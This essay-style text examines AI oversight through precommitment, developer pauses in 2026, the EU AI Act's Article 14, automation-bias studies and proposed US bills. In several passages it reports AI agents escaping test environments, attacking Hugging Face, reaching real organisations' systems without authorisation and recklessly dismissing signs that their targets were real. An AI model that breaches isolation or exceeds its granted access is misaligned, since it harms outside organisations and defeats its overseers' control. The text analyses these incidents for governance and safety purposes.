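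Hinton's recent statements leave the matter more open. Magdaleno (2026) reports in *KI als Mutter* that Hinton again proposed AI modelled on a mother at the Starmus science festival in Tenerife in October 2026. He also warned there that machines may understand things that people never will, just as rats will never understand prime numbers. But according to EconoTimes' *2024 Nobel Laureate Geoffrey Hinton Says Future AI Must Protect People*, he also asked whether developers could create a protective disposition that would survive a system's changes to its own code.

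He expects some machines to stop caring about people, or never to care about them, and thinks only other caring superintelligences could restrain those machines. That would work best if different teams had built the machines in different ways. If 100 machines were all copies of one model, a flaw that turned one against people would probably be present in the other 99.

Hinton wants other safeguards besides an AI's care for people. Constantin reports that in October 2026 Hinton and hundreds of other scientists signed an open letter calling for a global organisation that would decide how securely developers must confine models capable of hacking, and would keep a register of escapes. According to Ma, Hinton also wants governments to have independent evaluators test new models. These measures would be most useful while people can still refuse to run a system if nobody has been able to confirm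 that it cares about them.

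## Rules decided in advance and whether they hold under pressure

A developer will find it hardest to refuse to run an AI system just after spending billions of dollars to build it. Refusing can be easier if the developer has decided beforehand what would make it stop. Precommitment means binding oneself now to a later choice, so that pressure or argument cannot easily change it. The hospital's two-signature rule is a small example. AI companies have adopted much larger precommitments since 2023, and several of those commitments have come under pressure.

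### Ulysses and his crew

In *Ulysses and the Sirens* (1979), the Norwegian social theorist Jon Elster took his model of precommitment from Homer. The Sirens sing so beautifully that sailors steer towards them and die. Ulysses wants to hear the song and survive, so while his ship is still out of earshot he has his crew tie him to the mast and plug their own ears with wax. He tells them to tie him tighter if he asks to be let go. When he hears the song he signals for release, and they tighten the ropes and row on.

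In Elster's analysis, Ulysses is not fully rational, because he knows he will choose badly once he hears the song, but he is rational enough to prepare while he is calm. Elster distinguishes binding oneself from making a resolution, such as deciding to eat less. To bind himself, a person must change something in the outside world so that he is more likely to make the choice he intends, as a dieter does by giving a neighbour the key to the larder.

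Ulysses stayed tied to the mast only because his crew could not hear the Sirens. If they had heard the song too, they would have untied him or steered for the rocks themselves. In *Ulysses Unbound* (2000), Elster became more doubtful that this model fits groups, because a society, unlike a person, has nobody outside it to enforce its commitments. He added that people who write constitutions often want to bind their opponents and successors more than themselves. Outsiders could hold an AI company to its rules, but so far AI companies have mostly written and enforced the rules themselves.

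### One threshold in practice

A capability threshold is a form of precommitment, because it settles in advance when a developer must have safeguards ready or stop. For example, the second version of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework (April 2025) sets a "Critical" threshold for skill at cyberattacks, roughly the ability to find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-defended systems without human help. The framework requires safeguards for a model at that level during development, not just before release. It also requires OpenAI to halt further development until it has specified safeguards good enough for that level.

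The trigger took effect on 7 August 2026, when OpenAI concluded that Astra, an upcoming model, might have reached the Critical level, according to the company's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026). OpenAI then required its strictest security for all work involving Astra and began monitoring every use of the model with tools. Work that did not yet meet the new standard stayed paused, as did the largest planned reinforcement learning run. The monitoring alone added about 20 percent to the computing needed for the work it covered.

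Training that already met the new standard continued, so the stop was only partial. This satisfied the framework only if the safeguards were good enough for a Critical model, and OpenAI both set that standard and judged whether it had met it.

OpenAI acted before it had proof that Astra was dangerous. Anthropic had acted similarly in May 2025, when it applied stricter safeguards to Claude Opus 4 because it could not rule out that the model had passed a threshold for helping people make weapons. OpenAI's monitoring follows the same principle on a smaller scale. Staff are expected to pause an activity if the system raises a highest-priority alarm and they cannot show within 30 minutes that it is false. The principle is much harder to follow for a company's main model, because a false alarm can delay the company by months, while one in monitoring may waste only a few hours of computing.

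### Evidence that comes too late

Bengio and colleagues describe an "evidence dilemma" in which acting early risks the wrong measure and waiting risks the harm. This makes it hard to decide where to set a trigger. Suppose a model becomes dangerous at 100 points on some test, scores double every four months, and the necessary safeguard takes eight months to build. A developer that keeps training while it builds the safeguard has to start at 25 points, because the score will double twice before the safeguard is ready. If it tests its models only every four months, a model just below the trigger at one test can score almost twice as much at the next, so the trigger has to be 12.5 points. A model at that level is far from dangerous, so the case for acting rests mostly on a forecast.

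If a rule reliably makes the developer halt training whenever a test shows that a model has passed the trigger, the score cannot rise while engineers build the safeguard. The trigger then only has to allow for progress during the four months between tests, so it can be set at 50 points. A company that is certain to stop can therefore wait for better evidence than one that probably won't stop.

Both calculations assume that somebody is looking at the evidence. According to The Next Web's *OpenAI split up the team that assessed catastrophic model risks* (2026), the breakout that led to the attack on Hugging Face went on for months before anyone caught it. A rule triggered by an accident also works only if people can survive the first one. In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026), Dario Amodei writes that the Hugging Face incident did little economic damage, but that an equally misaligned swarm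 of agents might be able to take over the entire internet within 6 to 12 months. If he is right, the incident gave people a usable warning but only a short time to act on it.

### Who has to prove what

When the evidence is inconclusive, the outcome depends on who has the burden of proof. A company must show that a new medicine is safe and effective before selling it in the United States, so the medicine stays off the market if nobody knows. For chemicals, American law long put the burden on the regulator. Scientists had known for decades that asbestos kills when the Environmental Protection Agency banned most asbestos products in 1989, after ten years of work. In 1991 a court overturned most of the ban because the agency had not shown that it had chosen the least burdensome remedy.

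The Statement on Superintelligence, which the non-profit Future of Life Institute published in October 2025, calls for a ban on developing superintelligence, "not lifted before there is broad scientific consensus" that developers can do it safely and controllably, and strong public support. Signatories include Hinton, the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio and the Apple co-founder Steve Wozniak. As with a new medicine, nobody would have to prove that superintelligence is dangerous in order to keep it banned. Legislators in Britain and the United States introduced bills for a ban in September 2026, but no government has enacted one.

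The stakes are a reason to make developers prove that their systems are safe. An overseer who requires odds of 1,000 to 1 that a system is safe has in effect already done this. Developers can also produce the evidence most easily, because only they have full access to the systems.

Opponents reply that the condition may be impossible to meet, since scientists can hardly agree about the safety of a machine that nobody has built. Supporters can answer that developers could gather evidence from weaker systems, and that if no such evidence would convince most scientists, nobody should build the machine. That answer is sound if weaker systems resemble stronger ones. If they don't, the ban would be permanent, and its supporters should defend it as such. Opponents also point out that nobody has defined where superintelligence begins, so courts would have to decide which projects the ban covers.

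Delaying AI can also lead to deaths. Amodei mentions that his father died of a disease that became curable a few years later, and he expects AI to cure most major diseases within 5 to 10 years. If a burden of proof delayed a safe system by three years, the people it would have saved in that time would die. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), Amodei calls stopping or pausing AI development "both infeasible and undesirable". He gives three reasons: authoritarian states must not build AI first, its benefits are great, and he believes people can build it safely. The first two concern the harm of waiting, while the third is the claim that the Statement would require him to prove.

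### The OpenAI board in November 2023

The best-known test of a binding rule at an AI company concerned the dismissal of a chief executive, not a dangerous model. OpenAI's founders had placed the company under a non-profit board whose duty was to humanity, not to investors. The board could dismiss the chief executive at any time, even if this destroyed the company's value. On 17 November 2023 it removed Sam Altman, saying that he had not been "consistently candid in his communications".

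Five days later OpenAI announced Altman's return. Microsoft, the largest investor, had offered jobs to him and to anyone who followed him. More than 700 of about 770 employees signed a letter threatening to accept unless the board resigned. Ilya Sutskever, a board member who had voted to remove Altman, also signed. Many employees admired Altman, and many expected to sell shares in a planned deal that valued the company at about $86 billion. According to the letter, the board had told executives that letting the company be destroyed "would be consistent with the mission". Three of the four directors who had removed Altman left the board.

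The pressure came from money and loyalty, and a rival employer made employees' threat to leave credible. The rule worked as written, since nobody disputed that the board could dismiss Altman, but the board could not make anyone stay. Unlike Ulysses' crew, whose ears were plugged with wax, OpenAI's employees felt the same pull as their chief executive and could leave. The hospital would face the same problem if it had the right to shut down its agent but could not run the network afterwards.

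The directors also gave almost no details at the time, so employees had no stated reason to check and weigh against their loyalty. A law firm that later investigated for OpenAI attributed the dismissal to a breakdown in trust, not to worries about product safety. The episode is therefore weak evidence about what would happen if a board stopped a model and published test results showing why. Employees might then side with the board, since many people in the industry now want more caution. Constantin reports that 1,134 people at AI companies signed a July 2026 petition asking for government help in pacing the most advanced AI development.

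### Promises to pause, rewritten

In its first Responsible Scaling Policy, in September 2023, Anthropic promised to pause training more powerful models if its safeguards were not ready for them. It has since revised the policy several times. About a week before releasing Claude Opus 4 in May 2025, it narrowed the security standard for that class of model so that the standard no longer covered some attacks by insiders. In the third version, in February 2026, Anthropic no longer promised to pause regardless of what competitors did. Jared Kaplan, its chief science officer, told *Time* magazine that stopping would not have helped anyone while competitors continued. In the new version, Anthropic promised regular public reports on risk, and a delay if it was ahead of its competitors and judged the risk of catastrophe significant.

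OpenAI had made a related change in April 2025. Its framework now allows it to relax its requirements if another developer releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. It must first confirm that the danger has changed, publicly announce that it is relaxing them, and keep its safeguards stricter than the other developer's. The same revision removed persuasion from the abilities the framework tracks.

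Rivalry was the stated pressure in both cases, and the reasoning had some merit. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) compares the companies to players in the prisoner's dilemma. Suppose, using invented scores, that two companies each get 3 points if both slow down and 2 if both race. If only one races, it gets 4 and the other gets 1. Each company gains a point by racing whatever the other does, so both race and end up with 2 instead of 3. A company that unconditionally promises to slow down risks getting only 1.

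A conditional promise can work better. If each company will slow down as long as the other does, and can see at once when the other starts to race, neither can expect to keep the 4 points for long, and slowing down becomes the better choice for both. This fails if they cannot see clearly what the other is doing, because a company that wrongly suspects the other of racing will start racing too and give the other a real reason to follow. Scientific American's *Anthropic warns AI could soon start improving itself. Critics aren't convinced* reports that Anthropic wanted any global pause to include the leading developers and a credible way to show that they had slowed. OpenAI's clause about competitors has no such mechanism and lets OpenAI alone decide when another company's conduct has released it from a promise.

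### A disputed reorganisation and two pauses

After the attack on Hugging Face in July 2026, OpenAI paused the training of its latest models for two weeks. Axios reports that Altman called the attack the first security breach he had experienced "viscerally" and said it had forced the pause. Alarm seems to have led to restraint, as Jonas hoped fear would. The framework's threshold played little part in the initial decision to pause, because OpenAI concluded only on 7 August that Astra might have reached it.

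In August the Financial Times reported that OpenAI had disbanded its Preparedness team at the end of July. The team assessed whether models posed catastrophic risks and designed ways to contain them. OpenAI denied the report. A spokesperson told The Next Web that research leaders for cyberattacks, for biology and chemistry, and for self-improving AI all reported to the head of safety. In both accounts, responsibility was now divided by subject among senior staff. The pressure was probably financial, since OpenAI was preparing to sell shares to the public and Altman had told staff to cut what he called "side quests".

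The rule survived the reorganisation, since OpenAI applied the Critical threshold about a week later. The Next Web also suggests that the change might help, because specialists who work beside the engineers may notice more than a separate team whose warnings go unread. But a single, separate team could be held responsible for a bad decision, and it had fewer reasons to want the product finished. The Next Web proposes judging the new arrangement by whether OpenAI announces its next pause itself or someone else discovers the need for one.

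The result came within weeks and was mixed. On 20 September an agent that was supposed to have no internet access sent a query to a public chatbot. Five days later, OpenAI published a technical report and stopped all use of its most capable models, according to *OpenAI pauses training a second time* (Kahn, 2026). That counts in OpenAI's favour, but earlier the same week Transluce, an outside research firm, had said that an OpenAI agent might have tried to hack a cryptocurrency exchange on 19 and 20 September, and OpenAI had not answered Kahn's questions about this.

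The second pause also showed that the remedy for the first was inadequate. In August OpenAI had announced stronger barriers between its test environments and the internet, but the new escape exposed a gap in them. A threshold rule can fail in this way even if the developer follows it completely, because the developer may be wrong about whether the required safeguards work. OpenAI promised to resume only after confirming that the gap was closed and testing the whole system further.

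The pause lasted 11 days. It ended on 1 October, according to Radar Digital's *OpenAI resumes AI training with internet blocked* (2026), but BNN Bloomberg's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026) reports that OpenAI did not announce the resumption until 23 October. Competitors who wanted to match OpenAI's restraint may not have known for about three weeks that it was over. Fortune (2026) quotes Steven Adler, a former OpenAI employee, on the need for "predictable, verifiable pacing across the frontier, not just ad hoc decisions to slow down". He said this before the September pause, but the pause fits his complaint well.

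### Anthropic's six weeks

On 30 November 2026, Amodei announced that Anthropic had delayed the pretraining of its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January. In a passage quoted in *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026), he says that no incident prompted the delay. The company had recently decided that its next models needed better alignment and security than it could yet provide. *Anthropic delays next frontier Claude model pretraining to January* (Rojas, 2026) reports that the company also moved more than 100 technical staff from advancing its models to safety projects.

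Competition gave Anthropic a reason not to wait. Amodei calls the six-week delay "very substantial" because the leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. The delay is therefore some evidence that a company can hold back without first being frightened by an accident. It is weaker evidence for precommitment, since Anthropic set the higher standard shortly before applying it. In Elster's terms, the company resisted temptation without binding itself beforehand, which is admirable but a poor guide to what will happen next time.

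The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, estimated that the six-week delay would postpone dangerous capabilities by a median of only two to three days, or about 5 to 7 percent of the delay (Lifland, 2026, *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*). The group thinks its model slightly underestimates the effect. Anthropic's other research continues during the delay, so the training run can use better methods when it starts.

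A second measure may matter more. As an experiment, Anthropic will wait 14 days before using each new frontier model to build more capable ones. Lifland's median estimate is that if Anthropic kept to this throughout a period of very fast progress, AI would take over all AI research about two weeks later than otherwise, and nearly all white-collar work about four weeks later. Amodei wants the law to require a wait of 60 to 90 days, which the same modelling suggests would delay these milestones by about 2 months and 3.5 to 5 months respectively. A short wait repeated for every model has a larger effect than a longer single wait, because each model helps to build the next. The waiting period is also closer to a true precommitment, since it covers models that do not yet exist.

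Anthropic's stated aim was to have better safeguards when training begins, so the delay's success depends on those safeguards as well as on its length. If 100 people work on them for the whole six weeks, they will do 600 weeks of work, or more than 11 years' work for one person. Outsiders can judge the delay better once they see what that work produced.

### Goertzel's charge of self-deception

The AI researcher Ben Goertzel had dismissed the slowdown before it began. Goertzel (2026), in *The Depth-Psychology of Dario's Precalculatedly Abortive "AI Slowdown"*, replied to Amodei's first essay two days after it appeared. He does not accuse Amodei of lying. His argument is about how people come to believe their own accounts of why they act:

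1. Natural selection gave people some motives that serve themselves and others that serve their group.
2. In small bands the two mostly agreed, but in a society of millions they often conflict.
3. The conflict is painful, so people form a picture of themselves in which they handle it better than they do.
4. The reasons a person gives are the ones this picture needs, which may not be the ones that moved him.
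5. In the call for a slowdown, sincere worry is tangled up with self-interest and elitism, and the people making the call cannot be relied on to separate them.

The first four steps apply to everybody, as Goertzel acknowledges by including his readers and his own past grandiosity. A developer who opposed any slowdown would also have a flattering story about his motives, so the theory cannot show which policy is right. A slowdown that serves Anthropic's interests may still be good for everyone else. Goertzel also has an interest in how the dispute turns out, since he has spent his career trying to build general AI.

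Goertzel's argument is more damaging to promises that depend on what the people making them believe. Amodei writes that Anthropic would stop if it ever came to believe that AI could not be built safely. The people who would have to reach that conclusion would lose a great deal of money and status by doing so. If Goertzel is even partly right, they would be among the last to reach it, and they would not notice that they were resisting. A threshold that outsiders can test avoids this weakness because it does not depend on anyone's sincerity.

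Actions that require sacrifice are better evidence of motive than an essay. Anthropic gave up six weeks in a close race and moved staff away from the work that earns its revenue, which a purely self-serving company would have little reason to do. But Karpf (2026), in *Okay, But Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, had pointed out in September that Amodei was not worried enough to delay Anthropic's sale of shares to the public. People can be willing to make a moderate sacrifice for a principle but not a much larger one, and stopping altogether would require a far larger sacrifice than the six-week delay.

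### Rewriting, rigidity and outside enforcement

A company that writes its own rules can change them when they begin to hurt it. Anthropic and OpenAI both did so openly and gave reasons. Some of the changes may have been improvements, since nobody writing a framework in 2023 could have foreseen swarms of agents escaping from test environments. OpenAI announced another revision in August 2026 for that reason. But a company is most likely to find good arguments against a rule when the rule starts to cost it money.

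Rules that nobody can change are dangerous in another way. If Ulysses had seen a rock ahead and shouted a warning, his crew would have tied him tighter. Stopping all work on a dangerous model would also stop the tests that might show how to make it safe. OpenAI avoided this in August by moving its safety and alignment work into the more secure environments first.

A company can allow revisions to its rules and still limit the damage that pressure does. For example, it could require that any weakening of a rule take effect only after six months and never apply to a model already in training. A rule written in calm conditions would then still apply to the model that tempts the company to weaken it, and engineers could correct mistakes in the rule for later models. Under such a requirement, Anthropic could not have narrowed its security standard a week before releasing the model that had to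 meet it. The requirement would also need protection, because the company could otherwise suspend it under the same pressure.

Karpf concludes that outsiders have to do the enforcing. Amodei had proposed that independent evaluators work inside AI companies with roughly an employee's access, and he compared them to the supervisors regulators place in banks. Karpf objects that bank supervisors are effective only because the government can seriously penalize banks that ignore them. An evaluator invited by the company can publish a warning, which may be enough if the public or investors react, but cannot stop a training run.

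By November the disagreement had narrowed. Amodei now wants governments to be able to block the training and release of a model that poses an unacceptable risk. Lifland expects the science of risk assessment to leave many such decisions open to dispute. He still supports the power because he thinks it is better than trusting companies to weigh the risks and benefits of their own activities for the public.

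Governments feel pressure too, especially from rivalry with other governments. Amodei says American models are rarely more than 6 to 12 months ahead of Chinese ones, and Lifland thinks making the risk very small would take many years of slower development. If both are right, an American regulator acting alone could hold a company back for at most a year before facing the same choice the companies face now. Lifland therefore wants the United States to pause first, to gain time and show China it is serious, and then negotiate a slowdown covering both countries.

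## The human overseer in law and in practice

AI laws leave much of the work of recognising dangerous models to individual overseers, often employees of the organisation that uses the system. The laws are based on the assumption that a person with the power to stop a machine will pay attention, notice its mistakes and act on them. Experiments give reason to doubt each part of that assumption.

### What Article 14 requires

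Article 14 of the European Union's AI Act covers "high-risk" systems, such as software that screens job applicants or decides which emergency patients to treat first. The European Commission's *Article 14* gives the current text. Developers must design these systems so that people can oversee them effectively, and must enable the overseers to:

- understand what the system can and cannot do, and watch for faults
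- remain aware of automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output without enough scrutiny
- interpret the output correctly
- disregard, override or reverse the output
- stop the system safely, with a button or something similar

When a system identifies people remotely by their faces or other physical features, Article 14 requires at least two competent people to confirm a match separately before anyone acts on it. European or national law can waive this rule for policing and border control, where someone may lose their freedom because of a false match.

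None of this applies yet, because an amendment that took effect on 27 July 2026 postponed the rules for high-risk systems. CADE Project's *AI Omnibus enters into force across the European Union* gives the new dates as 2 December 2027 for the uses listed in the Act, such as recruitment, and 2 August 2028 for AI built into products such as machinery, toys and lifts.

The powers to override and stop a system matter only if the overseer sees a reason to use them. Article 14 addresses this by having developers help overseers stay aware of their bias. But people can know about a bias and still have it, and Article 14 does not require anyone to measure how many mistakes overseers catch.

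### Whether people catch a machine's mistakes

Even experts can accept a machine's mistakes. In 2023 the radiologist Thomas Dratsch and colleagues asked 27 radiologists to assess 50 mammograms using suggestions that supposedly came from an AI. The researchers had deliberately made some suggestions wrong. Very experienced radiologists assessed 82 percent of the images correctly when the suggestion was right and 46 percent when it was wrong. Among inexperienced radiologists, accuracy fell from 80 to 20 percent.

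Training may help. *What is Human in Judgment?* (Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin, 2026) compared 236 cadets at the US military academy at West Point with 702 members of the public of similar age and education. Participants had seven or ten seconds to judge whether an aircraft was friendly or hostile by the shape of its wings and tail. In most rounds, they then received advice from an AI or a human analyst and could change their answer. The advice was right or wrong at random.

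In the easier rounds, where participants could check the advice against the picture, the public switched to a wrong answer in 9.0 percent of trials with AI advice and the cadets in 3.9 percent. Only about half of that advice was wrong, so the rates at which people followed wrong advice were about twice as high. After adjusting for age, skill and experience with AI, the researchers put the rates at 18.2 percent for the public and 8.3 percent for the cadets.

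The cadets also changed their answers nearly twice as often when told that their adviser had been extensively tested as when told that it was still being tested. The public made almost no distinction. The cadets' response is a sign of good reasoning, since it took evidence of reliability into account. But they took the survey three years after the public did, when AI was more familiar, so the experiment cannot show that their training made the difference. Kahn and colleagues also report that both groups rejected correct advice in about 45 percent of trials. This figure probably overstates their distrust, because it appears from the trial counts to include people whose first answer already agreed with the AI.

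People may also accept wrong advice because they have little reason to check it. *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025) lists nine studies that found automation bias and four that did not. The four that did not all tested experts on tasks that matched their own work. Five of the nine that did used online workers, who had no stake in the answer and earned more by finishing quickly. Bengio and colleagues describe an experiment with 2,784 people, who corrected an AI's mistakes less often when doing so took extra effort, and also when they had a favourable view of AI. The results from Dratsch's radiologists are a reason not to rely too much on expertise, although no patient's treatment depended on their answers.

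### People and AI together

To find out whether an overseer who misses many mistakes is still better than none, researchers have to compare the person alone, the AI alone and the two together. *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) pooled 106 experiments that made this comparison, published between January 2020 and June 2023. In more than 95 percent of the systems examined, the person made the final decision after seeing the AI's answer.

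People working with an AI did better than people working alone (Hedges' g = 0.64), but worse than the better of the two, person or AI, working alone (g = −0.23). Hedges' g expresses the gap between two averages as a multiple of how much individual results usually vary. A g of 0.2 is small and 0.5 is medium.

When people were better than the AI at a task, the combination outperformed both (0.46), but when the AI was better, adding a person made the results worse than the AI's alone (−0.54). One set of experiments found both effects with an AI that was 73 percent accurate on each task. People classified 81 percent of bird pictures correctly alone and 90 percent with the AI. When identifying fake hotel reviews, they were 55 percent accurate alone and 69 percent accurate with the AI, still below the AI's own 73 percent. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are worse at a task are also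 worse at judging when to trust the AI.

Showing people an explanation of the AI's answer, or how confident the AI was, made no significant difference on average. This is discouraging because Article 14 calls for overseers to use such tools to interpret a system's output.

These results are discouraging for human oversight of a more capable AI, but they measure average performance, and an overseer's main job may be to prevent a rare disaster. Suppose the hospital's agent proposes 1,000 repairs. Thirty have trivial faults that would each do 1 unit of harm, and one would shut down intensive care and do 500 units. The engineer misses all the trivial faults and wrongly refuses 40 sound repairs, each refusal doing 1 unit of harm, but she has an even chance of stopping the disaster. She lowers accuracy from 96.9 percent to about 93 percent, yet reduces the expected harm from 530 units to 320. Whether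 a human overseer is worth having therefore depends on how often she catches the worst mistakes, which few of these experiments tried to measure.

### Haste, boredom and trust

An engineer who approves 200 repairs in an eight-hour shift has less than two and a half minutes for each. If she signs the last one without reading it, she does so because she is tired and the other 199 were fine. The correction argument does not explain this lapse, because it blames bad judgement on feelings such as fear and attachment, and she is neither afraid of the agent nor fond of it. The better-reasoner argument does not explain it either, because it supposes that overseers weigh the reasons in front of them, and she approved the repair without weighing any.

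Ben Green, an expert on algorithmic fairness at the University of Michigan, says in Hindi (2025), in *Green*, that overseers are often "on a tight schedule" with many cases to review. *What Does It Mean for a Medical AI System to Be Right?* (2026) argues that automation bias is most dangerous when people are short of time and regard the system as an authority. However, *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026), which concerns pathologists, notes that experimental results on time pressure conflict and may depend on the task.

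The evidence on boredom is older. In 1948 the psychologist Norman Mackworth asked people to watch a pointer moving around a dial and report its occasional double jumps. They missed noticeably more jumps after the first half hour. Jeremy Wolfe and colleagues found in 2005 that people searching for targets in pictures missed 7 percent of them when half the pictures contained one, but 30 percent when only one picture in 100 did.

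A good machine rarely produces faults. If the agent improved from 500 unsound repairs in every 1,000 to 10, and the engineer missed faults at Wolfe's rates, she would miss 3 unsound repairs instead of 35. The hospital would be safer overall, but she would be about four times as likely to miss any particular fault, including the most dangerous one.

Trust adds to the problem. Kahn and colleagues cite a review by David Lyell and Enrico Coiera, which found that people made significantly more automation-bias errors with an aid that was always highly accurate than with one whose accuracy varied. It is reasonable to trust a reliable machine and to spend less time checking work that rarely needs correcting, but a series of such reasonable choices can lead a person to stop overseeing the machine altogether.

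Changes to the job might correct these failures, though staying calm or arguing better will not. Airports project images of fake weapons onto X-ray screens, which keeps screeners alert and shows how many they catch. A hospital could add 50 repairs with known faults to each month's requests and block them from the live network. If the engineer caught 35, the hospital would know she was catching about 70 percent of such faults. It would learn less about how well she catches kinds of fault that nobody had thought to plant. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) recommends including known-wrong cases in overseers' training and making sure that nobody's career suffers for overriding the system. Without that protection, an employer that counts completed cases will reward people for approving everything.

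### Green's objection

In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2021), Green surveyed 41 policies that require people to oversee the algorithms governments use. He argues that people are mostly unable to do what these policies ask of them. The policies therefore give a false sense of security, because an agency can adopt a faulty algorithm and point to the person who is supposed to correct it. If something goes wrong, that person takes the blame, while the agency and the company that sold the algorithm avoid it.

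He proposes that institutions do the reasoning earlier. Before adopting an algorithm, an agency would have to justify using one at all and give evidence that its planned oversight works. The public could then review this justification, and the agency could not go ahead without approval. For the hospital, this would mean testing engineers on planted faults before the agent worked on the live network, and publishing the results.

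Institutions also make mistakes, and an agency that wants to use an algorithm will be tempted to find evidence in its favour. But its officials would have months to examine one decision under the scrutiny of critics, while the engineer has only minutes for each of thousands of decisions. Green's proposal also puts the burden of proof on whoever wants to use the system. The proposal is harder to apply to a general-purpose agent, because an agency cannot test oversight for every task the agent might take on.

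### Petrov's decision

The most famous case for keeping a person in the loop is that of Stanislav Petrov, a Soviet lieutenant colonel. Shortly after midnight on 26 September 1983, he was on duty at an early-warning centre near Moscow when the computer reported that the United States had launched a missile. It then reported four more and rated the information highly reliable. Petrov had a few minutes to tell his superiors whether the attack was real. He reported a false alarm. Sunlight reflected from clouds had triggered the satellites' launch warnings.

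Petrov later gave several reasons for reporting a false alarm. He expected a real attack to involve hundreds of missiles, and told The Washington Post in 1999 that people "don't start it with only five missiles". He did not trust the warning system, which he knew was new. Ground radar showed nothing, although it could not yet have seen missiles that far away. He also described to the newspaper "a funny feeling in my gut". In 2013 he told the BBC that he had never been sure the alarm was false and put the odds at 50-50.

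His stated reasons were better than that. Suppose, with invented figures, that the chance of an American attack on a given night was 1 in 100,000, and the chance of a false alarm was 1 in 1,000. If an attack was certain to set off the alarm, the odds after the alarm were still about 100 to 1 that it was false. Suppose also that only 1 percent of real attacks would begin with as few as five missiles, but half of all false alarms would show so few. Seeing five missiles then multiplies the odds of a false alarm by 50, to about 5,000 to 1. An officer could have done this calculation in advance, but could hardly have done it in the middle of the night with sirens sounding.

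Petrov's decision disproves the claim that people under extreme pressure always defer to a machine, but a single case cannot show how often they resist. It also cannot show whether his gut feeling helped, because the feeling and his reasons supported the same decision. He may have felt uneasy because he had already noticed that an attack with only five missiles made no sense. Only cases in which feeling and reasons disagree could separate their effects. Petrov also had no authority to launch anything, and his superiors might have waited for radar confirmation even if he had called the attack real.

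Rejecting a computer's correct output has also killed people. In 1988 the American warship USS Vincennes shot down an Iranian airliner with 290 people on board. According to Kahn and colleagues, the ship's combat system had correctly identified the aircraft as civilian, but the crew, under extreme stress, rejected the identification. Anyone who cites Petrov as proof that people should trust their instincts over computers has to explain why the Vincennes crew was wrong to do so.

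Petrov also had an advantage that overseers of a highly capable AI may lack, because nobody had designed the false alarm to fool him. His best reason for doubting it was that it looked implausible, and an AI trying to convince people of an attack could avoid such an obvious flaw.

### A connection nobody checked

In 2026 some overseers at Anthropic failed without facing any decision as dramatic as Petrov's. The company tests its models' hacking skills by asking them to break into made-up systems inside closed environments. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) disclosed on 30 July that some of these environments had been connected to the internet, although the instructions told the models they had no internet access. In three incidents, models gained unauthorised access to the systems of real organisations.

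The cause was a misunderstanding between Anthropic and the outside company that built the tests. Neither noticed the open connection. Anthropic says checking the connections before the tests and watching the logs during them would have helped to expose it. Anthropic later found a fourth incident, from January, so the problem had gone undetected for about six months. The two affected organisations that Anthropic had reached by 30 July had not noticed anything either.

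This was mainly a failure of ordinary care. The models did not have to persuade anyone or defeat a barrier to get out, and there is no sign that fear or affection influenced the people in charge. Either of two organisations could have caught the mistake, but a second check helps only if someone actually does it. If two people each overlook a fault one time in ten and look separately, both will overlook it about one time in 100, but if each assumes the other has looked, neither will look. This is why the word "separately" matters in Article 14's rule for identifying people.

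Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) acknowledged in August that the company had largely relied on a single layer of defence. It also reported that by spring the company was producing practice environments for training its models faster than it could vet them. The company stopped all changes for about a month to review the environments and flagged more than 10 percent for faults. Automated monitors had caught some of the flawed environments earlier, but human reviewers had wrongly dismissed the warnings as false alarms. People had also overruled correct information from machines on the *Vincennes*, with far worse consequences.

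Carelessness was only part of the cause. In July Anthropic described the incidents as closer to an operational failure than to a failure of alignment. It revised that judgement in September, after finding that the models tended to dismiss evidence that their targets were real and pursued their tasks recklessly. It still believes that nothing would have happened if the environments had been properly isolated. A simple check would have protected outsiders from the models' faults, even before anyone knew how serious those faults were.

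### Oversight by outsiders

Anthropic found these incidents in its own records, which it began examining only after OpenAI disclosed the attack on Hugging Face. Outside auditors might have looked sooner. Reuters reported in December 2026 that six companies (Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX) had agreed to hire such auditors. The agreement builds on promises they made in the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which they signed with President Trump on 29 September. They must also form internal safety teams by 31 December, and minimum standards for internal controls are due by 31 January 2027.

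The commitments are voluntary, so a company that missed a deadline would not be breaking the law. Companies also hire their own auditors, as Enron did. An auditor who depends on a company for future work has a reason to be lenient, and cannot block a model.

Three proposals before Congress would give the government that power. According to *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026), each would create a regulator in the Commerce Department and a system for evaluating advanced models. They differ in who does the testing and what the government would need in order to block a model.

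| Proposal | Who tests the model | Who may block it | On what basis |
|---|---|---|---|
| MONITOR Act (Senator Adam Schiff) | Independent organisations | The government, by withholding approval | No release without approval |
| Revised FRONTIER Act (Representative Lori Trahan) | Independent organisations | The government | A finding of danger, without binding federal safety standards |
| SAFE AI Act (Representatives Don Beyer, Sara Jacobs and Celeste Maloy) | Government evaluators inside companies | The Commerce Secretary | Government safety standards, and whether release seems unacceptably dangerous |

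The differences matter most when the evidence is inconclusive. Under the MONITOR Act, a developer can't release a model until the government approves it, so doubt works against the developer. Under the FRONTIER Act, the government would have no binding standard to cite and would probably have to argue each case from the beginning. The SAFE AI Act falls between them, since it sets a standard that a model could fail, but the phrase "unacceptably dangerous" leaves the Secretary a good deal of discretion.

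The proposals also apply at different stages. The MONITOR Act would require approval before release, but a company can use a powerful model internally for months before then, and the escapes of 2026 happened during testing and training. The SAFE AI Act would have evaluators test models before internal use as well. A bill from Representative Ted Lieu would let the Department of Homeland Security order a company to shut down a model in certain emergencies, according to Roll Call's *AI companies would need ‘kill switch’ under new bipartisan bill* (2026). By then the model would already be running, and a shutdown might come too late.

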